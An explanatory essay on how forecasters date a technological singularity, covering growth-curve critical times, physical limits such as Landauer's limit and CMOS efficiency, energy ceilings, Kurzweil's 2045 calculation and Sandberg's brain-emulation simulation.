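# Estimating the date of a technological singularity from physical limits and repeated measurement

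## What a singularity date is a date of

A technological singularity is a proposed period of technological change so fast that earlier trends are no longer a guide to what follows. Forecasters have estimated its date since the 1960s. Their calculations differ a great deal, partly because they were dating different things.

The word "singularity" came into the subject from the mathematician John von Neumann. In 1958 his colleague Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation about technology accelerating towards "some essential singularity", beyond which human affairs could not continue in their familiar form. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good proposed a mechanism. He argued that because designing machines is intellectual work, a machine that surpassed people at all intellectual work could design a still better machine, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. The mathematician and novelist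 Vernor Vinge connected the word to Good's mechanism. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), he used it to mean the creation of greater-than-human intelligence, which he expected between 2005 and 2030.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil then popularized the idea with a different emphasis. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) wrote of "a rupture in the fabric of human history", but added that there is no mathematical rupture, because growth rates become enormous but stay finite. In another essay, *Reinventing humanity*, he called the singularity "a future period", which would have a beginning and an end rather than a single date.

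### Nine meanings

The futurist Anders Sandberg (2009) listed nine meanings of "singularity" in *An overview of models of technological singularity*. Two of them, accelerating change and self-improving technology, describe processes that can run for centuries, so nobody could say on which day they happened. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, used the word in this way in July 2026 when he said that the singularity was already under way and had no single tipping point.

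Other meanings have no date until someone adds a test. The emergence of superintelligence and the intelligence explosion both begin with an event, but a forecaster has to define what a machine must do for the event to count. A prediction horizon, the point past which the future is unforeseeable, depends on who is predicting and shifts as they learn more. Sandberg's list also includes a phase transition to a new form of social organisation and a "complexity disaster", in which growing interconnection ends in crisis. Historians might be able to date either one after it happened.

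That leaves two meanings with an exact date built in. If technology follows an S-shaped curve, the singularity can be the inflection point, where growth stops accelerating and starts to slow. One fit of this kind in Sandberg's survey, D. J. LePoire's study of physics, has its centre in 1925, so in this sense the singularity in physics has already happened. The other meaning is infinite progress, in which the rate of progress goes to infinity at a finite time. Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, uses this strict sense, defining a singularity as "infinite change of an observable quantity in finite time". Sandberg remarks that few people, if any, think infinite progress plausible. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, a report from Google DeepMind, note that people now use the word more loosely for any rapid take-off of AI, including growth with no mathematical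 singularity.

### Four kinds of date

A forecast that names a year usually answers one of four questions, and each deserves its own name.

A ceiling date is the year in which a trend, continued at its present pace, would meet a physical limit and stop. Sandberg's essay *Energy requirements of the singularity* gives an example using computations per joule of energy, which had been doubling about every 1.57 years. At that pace, they would reach Landauer's limit, the least energy a computer must dissipate to erase one bit, around 2048.

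A sufficiency date is the year in which computers can perform as many operations as some task is thought to need. Kurzweil's 2045 is a sufficiency date based on an amount of computation he judged large enough to transform society. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, a reconstruction of his argument, objects that he gives no clear reason why the transformation should happen at that amount rather than a much smaller one.

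The critical time, written t_c, is the date on which a fitted growth curve becomes infinite. In *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020), the economist David Roodman calculated a median critical time of 2047 from estimates of world output that reach back 12,000 years. The best-known critical time is Friday 13 November 2026, which Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues calculated in 1960 by fitting a curve to world population.

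A threshold date is the year in which something observable happens, such as an AI system taking over the work of AI researchers. Vinge's range of 2005 to 2030 is a forecast of this kind, and so is Good's opinion, which Vinge quotes, that an ultraintelligent machine would more probably than not arrive within the twentieth century. No such machine arrived by then, and we can see that the forecast failed because Good predicted an event. How easily a threshold date can be checked depends on how clear the test for the event is.

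Three of the years above, 2045, 2047 and 2048, refer to different things, so their closeness does not mean that they confirm one another. Kurzweil's 2045 concerns the supply of computation, Roodman's 2047 concerns a curve for economic output, and the 2048 date from Landauer's limit concerns the end of one kind of improvement. If anything, a hard limit on computing efficiency is a reason to doubt that output will grow to infinity.

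### Exponential, logistic and hyperbolic growth

Most of these dates depend on the shape of a curve. In exponential growth a quantity rises by a constant percentage each year, so its doubling time never changes. It grows without limit but is finite on every date.

Logistic growth begins in nearly the same way but levels off at a ceiling. *Financial bubbles* (Sornette and Cauwels, 2014) gives the example of a pair of sheep on an island. While grass is plentiful, the flock grows exponentially. As food runs short, growth slows, and the flock settles at the number the island can feed. In symbols, dy/dt = r·y·(1 − y/K), where y is the size of the flock, r its initial growth rate and K the ceiling. The flock adds the most sheep per year when it reaches half the ceiling, which is the curve's inflection point.

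In hyperbolic growth, the percentage growth rate rises with the quantity, so each doubling takes less time than the last. The table shows three quantities that start at 1 and at first grow by about 5 per cent a year.

| Years elapsed | Exponential | Logistic, ceiling at 100 | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.28 | 1.28 | 1.33 |
| 10 | 1.65 | 1.64 | 2.00 |
| 19 | 2.59 | 2.55 | 20 |
| 20 | 2.72 | 2.67 | infinite |
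| 100 | 148 | 60 | no value |
| 200 | 22,026 | 99.6 | no value |

After five years the columns are hard to tell apart. The logistic curve reaches its inflection point only after 92 years, and at year 20 it is still within 2 per cent of the exponential.

Logistic and hyperbolic growth are also more closely related than the table suggests. The paper *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* starts from the logistic equation and lets the ceiling move. If a growing population keeps raising its own ceiling, for instance because more people invent more ways of producing food, the ceiling never slows growth, and the growth can become hyperbolic. Much of the argument about singularities is over whether the relevant ceiling moves.

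### The growth equation and its critical time

A single equation covers both the exponential and the hyperbolic case:

dy/dt = s·y^(1+B)

Here y is the quantity, dy/dt is the amount it gains per year, s is a constant that scales the growth rate, and B is the growth exponent. Dividing both sides by y gives the proportional growth rate, s·y^B. If B is zero, this rate is always s and growth is exponential, but if B is above zero, the rate rises as y increases. This is Roodman's notation; other writers use a single letter for the whole power 1+B.

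To solve it, put everything that contains y on one side, a step that Smith and Moore set as an exercise for calculus students:

y^−(1+B) dy = s dt

Integrate both sides, and use the starting value y₀ at time zero to fix the constant:

y^(−B) = y₀^(−B) − s·B·t

Then solve for y:

y = (y₀^(−B) − s·B·t)^(−1/B)

When B is positive, the bracket shrinks steadily as time passes. Because y is the bracket raised to a negative power, y becomes infinite when the bracket reaches zero. That happens at

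t_c = y₀^(−B) / (s·B)

If g is today's growth rate, s·y₀^B, the critical time is 1/(B·g) years away. In the table g was 5 per cent and B was 1, which gives 1/0.05, or 20 years. With the same g and B at 0.5, the wait is 40 years, and it grows without limit as B approaches zero. Mathematicians call such a singularity "movable" because its date depends on the initial value as well as on the law of growth.

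### Infinitely many doublings in four years

The odd part is that an infinite amount of growth should fit into a finite time. A model by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, which Ord (2026) describes in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, makes it concrete. Suppose that computing speed doubles every two years, and that AI systems running on those computers take over the research that produces the doublings. The first doubling takes two years. The researchers now work twice as fast, so the second takes one year, the third takes six months, and so on:

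2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

Each term covers half of the time left before year four, so the total approaches four years but never passes it. The growth equation behaves the same way. Each doubling takes 2^(−B) times as long as the one before, which is half as long when B is 1 and about 68 per cent as long when B is 0.55. The total time is finite whenever this fraction is below one.

The later doublings in the sum are unrealistic. Ten doublings are complete about a day and a half before the end of year four, and the eleventh takes 17 hours. Twenty are complete two minutes before the end, and the twenty-first would require designing, manufacturing and installing a new generation of computers in sixty seconds.

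A singularity cannot occur if each step has a minimum duration, however short. Ord calls the time for one trip round the feedback loop the generation time, and shows that if it cannot fall below some fixed length, growth cannot become infinite by a given date, however large the improvement per trip. *Finite-Time Singularity Signature of Hyperinflation* makes the same point about prices. When time advances in discrete steps, prices grow extremely fast but stay finite, and an observer could hardly tell this growth from a true singularity until the last few steps.

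A more general obstacle is that physics limits how much information a civilisation can reach. Nothing travels faster than light, so the volume of space within reach grows at most with the cube of time. The Bekenstein bound also limits the information that a region of given mass and radius can hold. Sandberg combines these limits in *Energy requirements of the singularity* and calculates that the information within reach can grow no faster than the fourth power of time. That allows for an immense amount of information, but a finite amount on every date. Sandberg concedes in his survey that the argument applies less obviously to knowledge or economic value, since neither is a quantity of matter. But people and machines have to store knowledge somewhere, and they cannot have infinite storage.

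The model therefore fails at the critical time, t_c. If a hyperbola fits the data today, something that the equation leaves out must take over before t_c, so t_c is the latest date by which the curve must stop fitting. The equation does not specify whether growth will then level off, collapse or change in kind. The curve may still be useful. Ord points out that a hyperbola can be accurate for only a short time and yet cover a very large range of capability, because so much of its rise happens near the end. Hutter adds that present computers are very far from the physical limits, so growth that stopped only at those limits might be a fair approximation to a true singularity.

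### How uncertain a date is

The standard error helps show how far to trust a date like 2047. It measures how much an estimate would typically vary if the researcher repeated the analysis on new data from the same process. Roodman estimates the exponent B at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. As a rule of thumb, if the model is right, the true value lies within two standard errors of the estimate about 95 per cent of the time, which here gives a range of 0.45 to 0.65. For a quantity growing at 5 per cent a year, the formula 1/(B·g) gives a wait of 36 years for the central estimate, 44 years for the lowest value of B and 31 for the highest. The range for the date therefore spans 13 years, from 5 years before the central estimate to 8 years after it.

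A prediction interval is a range that should contain a future observation with a stated probability. It must allow for errors in the estimates and for future shocks, such as wars and epidemics. Roodman includes random shocks in his equation, so his result is a distribution of possible years. Its median is 2047, which means that the model puts the probability of an earlier explosion at 50%. Prediction intervals widen quickly under exponential or hyperbolic growth, and Genewein and colleagues warn that a median may then be of very little use to a decision-maker.

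Structural uncertainty is doubt about the equation itself, and neither of the other two measures includes it. For example, Roodman's preferred estimate gives a probability of about 10^−69 that output never explodes, yet he also writes that the projection conflicts with the laws of physics. The two statements are consistent because the probability assumes that the equation holds forever.

A small change to the growth equation can remove the singularity date. If the growth rate of y is proportional to y^(1+B), y has a critical time whenever it grows faster than exponentially, but Ord shows that this is peculiar to power laws. If the growth rate is proportional to y·log(y) instead, y outpaces every exponential but never becomes infinite. If the logarithm is raised to the power 1.01, a critical time reappears. No historical record is precise enough to distinguish a power of 1 from a power of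 1.01, so any critical time a forecaster reports depends partly on the data and partly on the choice of formula.

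## Physical limits and when current trends would reach them

Calculating a ceiling date takes less theory than calculating a critical time, because the forecaster does not have to assume anything about how intelligence or economies grow. The forecaster needs a physical limit, a measurement of present technology and a rate of improvement. In computing, forecasters most often use a limit on energy efficiency, the number of operations a machine can perform for each joule it turns into heat.

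### Landauer's limit

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer calculated the least heat that a computer must give off to erase one bit, a single 0 or 1:

kT ln 2

where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38×10^−23 joules per kelvin), T is the temperature in kelvins and ln 2 is about 0.69. At room temperature this comes to nearly 3×10^−21 joules. Markov, in *Limits on fundamental limits to computation*, notes that experimenters confirmed the principle in 2012.

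Erasing information produces heat because the information has to go somewhere. Lloyd explains in *Ultimate physical limits to computation* that the laws of motion never turn two different states into the same state, so information never disappears. If a computer resets a bit to 0 regardless of its previous value, the record of that value moves elsewhere, and it becomes heat once it leaks into the random motion of nearby molecules. Ordinary logic operations routinely lose information. For example, an AND gate outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1, so an output of 0 could have come from any of three pairs of inputs.

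To convert a limit on bit erasures into a limit on computation, a forecaster has to estimate how many bits an arithmetic operation erases. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) do this for 8-bit numbers in *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, a research note from Forethought. An operation takes in two numbers and returns one, so it loses at least 8 bits, which they round up to 10 to allow for intermediate steps. Landauer's limit allows about 3×10^20 erasures per joule, so the ceiling is 3×10^19 FLOP per joule. They put today's chips at about 10^13 FLOP per joule, which leaves room for a three-millionfold improvement, or 6.5 orders of magnitude.

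The 10 is the least certain number in this calculation. It assumes an ideal circuit that discards only the bits it must, while real processors can discard up to one bit per logic gate in every clock cycle, according to *Energy-Efficient Algorithms* (2016).

### What today's kind of chip could reach

In *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) calculated an upper limit on the energy efficiency of chips built with CMOS, the transistor technology in nearly all of today's processors. Their model adds up the energy a chip uses to switch transistors and to charge the wires between them.

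For the transistors, they start from Landauer's limit, kT ln 2. A bit stored behind an energy barrier that small would be unreliable, and they estimate that reliable storage takes 10 to 100 times more energy. They therefore allow between 3×10^−20 and 10^−18 joules per switch. A well-optimised circuit for multiplying two 4-bit numbers has about 300 transistors, of which about a tenth switch in a typical step, so their minimum is 30 switches per operation. Their maximum is 3,000, because a processor also needs circuitry to control the arithmetic. Together, these ranges imply between 3×10^14 and 10^18 FLOP per joule for the transistors alone.

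The wires are harder to improve. The energy needed to charge a centimetre of wire depends little on the size of the chip's features, so it has hardly fallen in the past 10 to 20 years. With both terms included, the central estimate is 4.7×10^15 FLOP per joule at 4-bit precision, thousands of times lower than the ceiling in the Forethought note. In a summary of the work, Ho and colleagues compare current hardware with the limit at 16-bit precision. NVIDIA's H100, a leading AI chip released in 2022, achieves 1.4×10^12 FLOP per joule, and they estimate a 50% chance that efficiency will stop improving before it reaches about 200 times that level, with a range of 50 to 1,000 times.

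Davidson and colleagues adopt the factor of 200 as the room left "within the current paradigm". The remaining four or so orders of magnitude therefore depend on a technology that nobody has yet built at scale. Such a technology may well appear, since engineers have got round apparent limits before. Markov notes that a standard optics formula implied that 193-nanometre lasers could not print features as small as 65 nanometres. Manufacturers used these lasers for chip generations down to 14 nanometres, by distorting the stencil so that the blurred image came out right. But he also notes that the industry once predicted 10-gigahertz processors in its roadmap, and the chips of that generation ran at 3 to 4 gigahertz.

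### Reversible computing

Landauer's limit applies only to operations that lose information. A NOT gate, which turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, loses none, so it has no minimum energy loss. In 1973 Charles Bennett showed that a computer could do any calculation using only steps that lose no information. Works in Progress' *Computers of the future* illustrates the method with the sum 3 + 5 = 8. An ordinary computer keeps the 8 and discards the 3 and the 5. A reversible computer keeps enough of a record to work backwards, copies out the answer and then runs the calculation in reverse, which recovers the energy instead of releasing it as heat.

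In principle, then, computers can exceed the ceiling of 3×10^19, but they can't avoid erasure entirely. Every computer makes errors, and Lloyd points out that removing an erroneous bit dissipates at least kT ln 2 of energy. Sandberg adds in *Energy requirements of the singularity* that new memory needs formatting, which is also a form of erasure. The practical objections are stronger. Experimenters have built reversible circuits that dissipate less than Landauer's limit at temperatures close to absolute zero, but Markov reports that they apparently fail to scale to large sizes. He also notes that conventional chips lose 30 to 60 per cent of their energy in wires and signal boosters, where reversible logic would save nothing. A forecast that stops at Landauer's limit assumes that these problems will last for several decades.

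### Limits on speed and density

Physics also limits how fast a computer can run, however little heat it produces. In quantum mechanics, a system with average energy E needs at least πħ/2E seconds to change into a state that a measurement could distinguish from the old one, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant, about 10^−34 joule-seconds. It can therefore perform at most 2E/πħ operations per second. Here E is all the energy the machine contains, including the energy of its mass, not the energy it consumes. A kilogram of matter contains 9×10^16 joules, by E = mc², so Lloyd calculates a maximum of 5.4×10^50 operations per second. Parallel processing does not raise this limit, because dividing the energy among more gates makes each gate proportionally slower.

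Lloyd stresses that there is no guarantee anyone will reach such limits. Reaching them in his example would require turning the whole kilogram into energy, at a temperature of several hundred million degrees. Clearing its errors would take 4×10^26 watts, about the output of the Sun. He estimates that a kilogram of ordinary matter storing one bit on each atomic nucleus could perform 10^40 operations per second.

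Heat removal is a more everyday constraint. Sandberg considers a solid ball of computing hardware, which produces heat throughout its volume but can shed it only through its surface. If each kilogram uses twice as much power, the largest ball that stays cool has half the radius, an eighth of the mass and a quarter of the total power. Past a certain point, using more power per kilogram reduces the amount of computing one machine can do.

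### Room for growth outside the chip

Davidson and colleagues estimate how much effective compute could still grow from all sources, of which efficient chips are only one. They leave aside regulation and other human constraints.

| Source of growth | Room, in orders of magnitude |
|---|---|
| Software | about 13 |
| Chip technology, up to Landauer's limit | about 6 |
| Chip production, using solar power on Earth | about 5 |
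| Chip production, using all the Sun's output | about 9 more |
| Total | about 33 |

The figures for chip production are based on how much energy is available. AI chips used 0.1 to 0.3 per cent of the world's electricity when the note appeared, and that share could perhaps rise a hundredfold. Solar power on Earth could increase the total supply about 3,000-fold, and collectors in space could multiply it by a further billion.

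The software figure is the largest and least certain, and it isn't based on any law of physics. It starts from an estimate that a person learns over a lifetime with about 10^24 operations of brain activity, and an assumption that GPT-6, then still in the future, would need 10^29 operations to train. Making the model's operations as useful as the brain's would therefore gain at least five orders of magnitude. The estimate adds another 4 to 12, on the grounds that brains are themselves far from optimal, and uses the middle of the range. The result depends a good deal on the training figure. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) puts recent frontier training runs at around 10^26 operations. If a model trained with that amount matched a person, the first step would yield two orders of magnitude instead of five.

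### The crossing date

Turning a ceiling into a date takes one line of algebra. A quantity that doubles n times grows by a factor of 2^n. It therefore reaches the limit when present × 2^n = limit, which means that n = log2(limit/present). If each doubling takes D years and the present measurement dates from year t0, the crossing date is

t* = t0 + D·log2(limit/present)

With the Forethought figures, the limit is three million times the present value, which is 21.5 doublings. At the historical doubling time of 1.57 years, chips would reach Landauer's limit 34 years after 2025, in 2059. The table also gives dates for two slower rates and for limits ten times lower and ten times higher.

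| Assumed limit, FLOP per joule | Doubling every 1.57 years | Every 2 years | Every 2.6 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3×10^18 | 2054 | 2061 | 2072 |
| 3×10^19 | 2059 | 2068 | 2081 |
| 3×10^20 | 2064 | 2075 | 2090 |

A tenfold error in the limit moves the date by only 5 to 9 years, because a factor of ten is 3.3 doublings. Changing the doubling time, D, from 2 years to 2.6 moves the date by 13 years, because the change applies to all 21.5 doublings. A 15 per cent error in D therefore moves the date as much as a tenfold error in the limit. Forecasters need to know the rate of improvement quite precisely, but a rough estimate of how many bits an operation erases is enough.

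When the limit is close, uncertainty about its value can affect the crossing date at least as much as uncertainty about the rate. The CMOS ceiling, at 200 times the H100's efficiency, is only 7.6 doublings away. Counting from the chip's release in 2022, efficiency would reach the ceiling in 2037 with a two-year doubling time and in 2042 with a doubling time of 2.6 years. Ho and colleagues allow a range of 50 to 1,000 times for the ceiling, which puts the two-year date between 2033 and 2042.

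Sandberg's date of 2048 for reaching Landauer's limit is 11 years earlier than the 2059 in the table, although both assume a doubling time of 1.57 years. Eleven years at that rate is seven doublings, a factor of about 130. Some of the difference arises because chips have improved more slowly than he assumed. The rest must come from the starting efficiency or the number of erasures per computation, but *Energy requirements of the singularity* states neither. It does report that the world's computers together used about a petawatt-hour a year and performed 10^20 operations per second, which is only about 10^9 operations per joule. From that average, assuming one erasure per operation, the limit was 38 doublings, or 60 years, away. The best hardware would therefore reach the limit much earlier than the average machine.

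In 2016, *Energy-Efficient Algorithms* estimated that current trends would reach the physical limit in 15 to 60 years, between 2031 and 2076. Under one assumption about how much information processors discard, they would reach it in under 18 years, before 2034. The 15-to-60-year range is wide because the estimate depends heavily on what counts as a computation.

The quantum speed limit gives a later date with the same weakness. Physics Today's *The ultimate speed limit for computers* (2009) reports a calculation by the physicists Lev Levitin and Tommaso Toffoli that a perfect quantum computer would be 10^16 times as fast as the processors of the time for the same energy. Levitin expected computers to reach that speed in 75 to 80 years if Moore's law held. A factor of 10^16 is about 53 doublings, so his dates of 2084 to 2089 imply one doubling every year and a half. The article gives a doubling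 time of two years for Moore's law, which would move the date to 2115. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson thought 75 years was extremely optimistic because he doubted that Moore's law would last more than another 20.

### How fast efficiency is improving

The figure of 1.57 years comes from the energy researcher Jonathan Koomey and three colleagues, who compared computers built between 1946 and 2009. The trend they found is known as Koomey's law. In *Our latest on energy efficiency of computing over time*, Koomey reports that he later re-examined the same data and found that the trend had slowed after 2000, with efficiency at full load doubling only every 2.6 years. Measurements by the chipmaker AMD for 2008 to 2016 almost exactly matched this slower rate.

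Koomey attributes the change to the end of Dennard scaling. For decades, shrinking transistors had also reduced their power use, so engineers could fit more on a chip without making it hotter. In the early 2000s, power use stopped falling as fast as size.

Later measurements also show that energy efficiency no longer doubles as quickly as it once did. *Evolution of Computing Energy Efficiency* (Prieto, Prieto and Escobar, 2024) found a doubling time of 2.29 years for high-performance computers between 2008 and 2023. For AI chips, the research group Epoch AI gave two years in *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024). Its more recent overview, *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), gives two inconsistent rates for leading chips. One is an improvement of roughly 40 per cent a year, which means doubling in just over two years. The other is a doubling time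 of about 2.7 years, which means improving by only 29 per cent a year. An example on the same page is closer to the slower rate, since NVIDIA's B200, from 2024, does about three times as much computation per watt as the A100 from 2020, which implies a doubling time of 2.5 years.

The current doubling time is therefore between 2 and 2.7 years, which would mean reaching Landauer's limit between 2068 and 2083. Progress is clearly slower than in the twentieth century. Estimates for the years since 2000 show no clear further slowdown, but one may be coming. Over the past decade, AI developers learned to work with less precise numbers, moving from 32 bits to 8 or 4, and each halving of the precision roughly doubles a chip's throughput. Epoch AI judges that most of the easy gains of this kind are over. Rates measured at a fixed precision exclude these gains, so they may be a better guide to future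 progress.

Other measures of efficiency give quite different rates. Most everyday computers sit idle much of the time, and Koomey found that their efficiency was improving faster in typical use than at full load. NVIDIA advertises a millionfold gain in AI output per megawatt over six generations of chips, in *Scaling Token Factory Revenue and AI Efficiency by Maximizing Performance per Watt*. That is 20 doublings, more than three per generation. But output per megawatt can also rise because software needs fewer operations for the same answer. Landauer's limit does not restrict that kind of gain, so this rate is not comparable with the formula's limit in FLOP per joule.

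### When energy use would reach its limits

The same formula works for energy supply. In *Energy requirements of the singularity*, Sandberg fitted exponential curves to the historical record and found that world electricity use had doubled every 19.3 years. At that pace, electricity use would equal all the sunlight falling on Earth in about 300 years and the Sun's entire output in 911 years. After 1,613 years, it would have used up the mass-energy of the solar system.

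These dates are for electricity, the fastest-growing part of the energy supply. Total energy use had doubled only every 44.8 years. *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) puts human energy use at about 0.01 per cent of the energy that reaches Earth. Use could therefore double 13.3 times before it equalled that energy, which would take nearly 600 years at 44.8 years per doubling, twice as long as for electricity. Another passage of the paper implies a share closer to 0.1 per cent. Using that figure would bring the date forward by 150 years, compared with 340 years for switching to electricity's doubling time.

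It is also doubtful that energy use has grown exponentially. Sandberg notes that total use has risen somewhat faster than an exponential, which would bring it to the limit sooner, but that use per person has been roughly level since the 1970s. If growth in total use since then has mostly followed population, it should slow as population growth does.

AI's own demand is growing much faster than either. According to Ostrovsky, data centres' power requirements have been doubling roughly every year. The Forethought ceiling for chips powered from Earth is 300,000 times the 2025 level, or 18.2 doublings, so at this rate AI would reach it in 2043. The International Energy Agency's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* reports a slower rate, with the electricity use of AI-focused data centres rising 50 per cent in 2025. At that rate, AI would reach the ceiling in 2056.

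Both dates assume that nothing changes along the way, but the source of the growth would have to change. Only the first hundredfold can come from AI taking a larger share of existing electricity, and at one doubling a year that share would reach its limit by about 2032. The remaining 3,000-fold requires the world's whole energy supply to expand, which would take 223 years at electricity's historical growth rate.

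Expansion could go much faster if robots did the building. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) describes a study by Damon Binder, who found that a minimal solar power system built by an economy with abundant robot labour could double in weeks. At that rate, a 3,000-fold expansion would take months. The article criticises the fact that almost nobody else has done this kind of calculation for AI-driven projects such as a Dyson sphere, a shell of collectors around the Sun. The last nine orders of magnitude in the Forethought estimate depend on such a structure. Capturing that much energy is physically possible, but there is very little basis for estimating when it would happen.

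The limits on energy and efficiency together set the nearest ceiling. Ho and colleagues calculate that if all the energy the world used in 2021 went into CMOS chips at their maximum efficiency, the chips could perform about 10^35 operations in a year at 16-bit precision. That is a billion times as many as a recent frontier training run uses. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reports that such runs have grown fivefold a year since 2020, and at that rate they would reach 10^35 operations in 2039. Nobody will devote the world's energy to a single training run, so this trend has to slow well before then.

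### Whether the limits bind this century

Erdil and Besiroglu considered physical limits as one of nine objections to explosive growth, which they define as world output rising by more than 30 per cent a year. They judged it very unlikely that such limits would prevent explosive growth this century. They estimated that physics would allow about 10^40 operations a year on Earth. Running a human brain takes perhaps 10^23 operations a year, so Earth could support 10^17 simulated workers, some ten million times the present population. Even if each worker needed as much energy as a person uses now, the workforce could still grow a thousandfold or more.

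Performing 10^40 operations with the sunlight estimated to reach Earth in a year would require about 7×10^15 FLOP per joule. That efficiency is close to the CMOS ceiling and far below Landauer's limit, so the estimate does not depend on exotic hardware, but it assumes that all of this sunlight powers computers.

Their conclusion is consistent with the crossing dates of 2059 to 2081, even though these all fall within this century, because the dates apply only to efficiency. Once chips can't get any more efficient, people can still build more of them and supply them with more energy, and total computation keeps rising as fast as the energy supply allows.

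If energy use grew in step with output, at 30 per cent a year, it would increase a thousandfold in 26 years and ten-thousandfold in 35. Erdil and Besiroglu also find that built-up land could expand only about a hundredfold, which would take 18 years at the same rate. Physical limits are therefore too distant to prevent explosive growth from starting, as they set out to show, but would end it within a few decades unless output could grow without using more energy and land.

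### What a ceiling date means

The crossing formula assumes that growth continues at full speed until it hits the limit, but real growth usually slows before then. If growth is logistic, the crossing date is approximately the inflection point, when the curve has reached half its ceiling. In the earlier table of growth curves, the exponential passes the logistic curve's ceiling of 100 after 92 years, when the logistic curve is only at 50. If chip efficiency followed a logistic curve up to Landauer's limit, with an initial doubling time of two years, then in 2068 it would be at half the limit and its annual percentage growth would have fallen by half.

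A ceiling date is the latest date by which a trend must have slowed. The slowdown could come much sooner, for example in the 2030s if CMOS reaches its limits and nothing replaces it. If the singularity is defined as an inflection point, the ceiling date is a reasonable estimate of when it will occur, provided that growth is logistic and the ceiling is correct.

Hyperbolic growth meets a ceiling differently. The growth equation implies that a quantity grows by a factor R in a time of

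T·(1 − R^−B)

where T is the wait until the critical time. Take Roodman's exponent of 0.55 and a present growth rate of 5 per cent, so that T is 36 years. If the ceiling is a thousand times the present level, the curve reaches it ten months before the critical time. If the ceiling is three million times the present level, the curve gets there less than four days before. The ceiling's height therefore hardly affects the date on which the curve has to break. Even an exact knowledge of the physical limits would not help a forecaster to decide whether t_c is 2047 or some other year. Models in which AI speeds up AI research behave in a similar way when their designers include a ceiling: growth accelerates, then levels off.

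A threshold date also doesn't have to be close to the date when chips reach a physical ceiling. The human brain runs on about 20 watts, and a common estimate of its activity, which Erdil and Besiroglu use, is 10^15 operations per second. That is 5×10^13 operations per joule, five times the efficiency of the chips in the Forethought note and 600,000 times below the ceiling. If those estimates are roughly right, human-level intelligence doesn't require efficiency close to Landauer's limit. An intelligence explosion could begin decades before chips reached that limit, and Sandberg allows that advanced thinking might need so little energy that the result would be a "quiet singularity". Chips could also reach the limit in 2068 without any singularity having occurred, because the calculation of that date doesn't consider what the chips can do.

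## When enough computation and electricity would be available

A sufficiency date comes from the same crossing formula as a ceiling date, but the forecaster replaces the physical limit with the amount of computation that some achievement would need. That amount is much harder to estimate than a physical limit, because no one has yet built a machine capable of the achievement. Most estimates start from the human brain.

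### Kurzweil's 2045

Kurzweil's date comes from multiplying computation per dollar by total spending. AI Impacts traces the steps through his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*. He expected $1,000 to buy 10^17 calculations per second by the early 2030s, and the world to be spending $10^12 a year on computing by then. That is a billion purchases of $1,000, so each year's new hardware would perform

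10^9 × 10^17 = 10^26 calculations per second

Kurzweil estimated the capacity of all living human brains at 10^26 calculations per second, or about 10^16 per person. On these figures, factories in the early 2030s would add that much computing capacity every year. He did not count this as the singularity because he thought it too small an expansion of intelligence. By the mid-2040s, he expected $1,000 to buy 10^26 calculations per second. The hardware made in a year would then perform 10^35 calculations per second, a billion times the human total, and he placed the singularity at that point.

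The factor of a billion is his own judgement, and AI Impacts suggests that it makes more sense as an upper bound. If he had only required matching the human total, his date would have been more than ten years earlier.

The calculation also requires very fast progress. Going from 10^17 to 10^26 takes 30 doublings, or one every five months between 2032 and 2045. Kurzweil believed that doubling times shrink, but at a constant two and a half years per doubling, the increase would take until 2107. Prices are already behind his schedule. NVIDIA's H100 performs about 10^15 operations per second and cost roughly $30,000, so $1,000 bought about 3×10^13 operations per second in 2022. To reach 10^17 by 2032, computation per dollar would have to double every ten months. Lower-precision arithmetic makes up only part of the shortfall.

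Software is the other weak point. Kurzweil wrote that computing capacity is "necessary but not sufficient", and expected brain research to supply the software, since the resolution of brain scanning was doubling every year. But AI Impacts notes that he never used this progress to estimate a date, so he could not show that the software would be ready when the hardware was.

### Sandberg's simulated dates

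In whole brain emulation, a machine would scan a human brain in fine detail and a computer would run the result, so nobody would need to understand intelligence to copy it. *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development* (Sandberg, 2014) estimates when the necessary hardware, scanning and neuroscience would each be available. Because all three dates are uncertain, it uses a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer repeatedly draws a random value for each uncertain input and calculates the resulting date.

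Each run starts with a random level of detail, centred on the electrical behaviour of individual neurons, which determines the computation needed. The budget is a random sum between $1 million and $1 billion, with each order of magnitude equally likely. The program then fits an S-curve to a random sample of historical data on the price of computing, which gives one possible projection of computation per dollar. The hardware date is the year when the budget can buy the required computation.

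In the simulation, serious scanning research begins at a random time within 30 years and takes ten more years, give or take ten. Neuroscience starts at the same time but has a larger standard deviation of 30 years. Emulation arrives on the latest of the hardware, scanning and neuroscience dates. If one run gave 2052 for hardware, 2041 for scanning and 2060 for neuroscience, emulation would arrive in 2060.

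Sandberg generated 100,000 scenarios. In a fifth of them, hardware never became good enough for emulation. In the rest, the median date for emulation was 2064, half of the dates fell between 2053 and 2080, and only 2.4 per cent came before 2040. Counting the failures lowers the probability of emulation by 2064 from 50 to 40 per cent and moves the median to the early 2070s, though Sandberg warns against taking the failure rate seriously.

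The choice of curve affected the estimated date more than the random draws did. When Sandberg replaced the S-curves with exponentials, the median moved from 2064 to 2115. The exponentials gave a later date, even though they have no ceiling, because they followed the slower long-run trend and missed the speed-up in the data after 2000. The 51-year shift is nearly twice the 27 years between the quartiles of the original result, so the original distribution alone badly understates the uncertainty.

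Hardware was the last obstacle in 56 per cent of scenarios and neuroscience in 35 per cent. When neuroscience comes last, computers keep getting cheaper in the meantime, and in some scenarios $1 million could run billions of emulations as soon as the first one worked. In those cases, nothing visible would have happened when hardware became sufficient.

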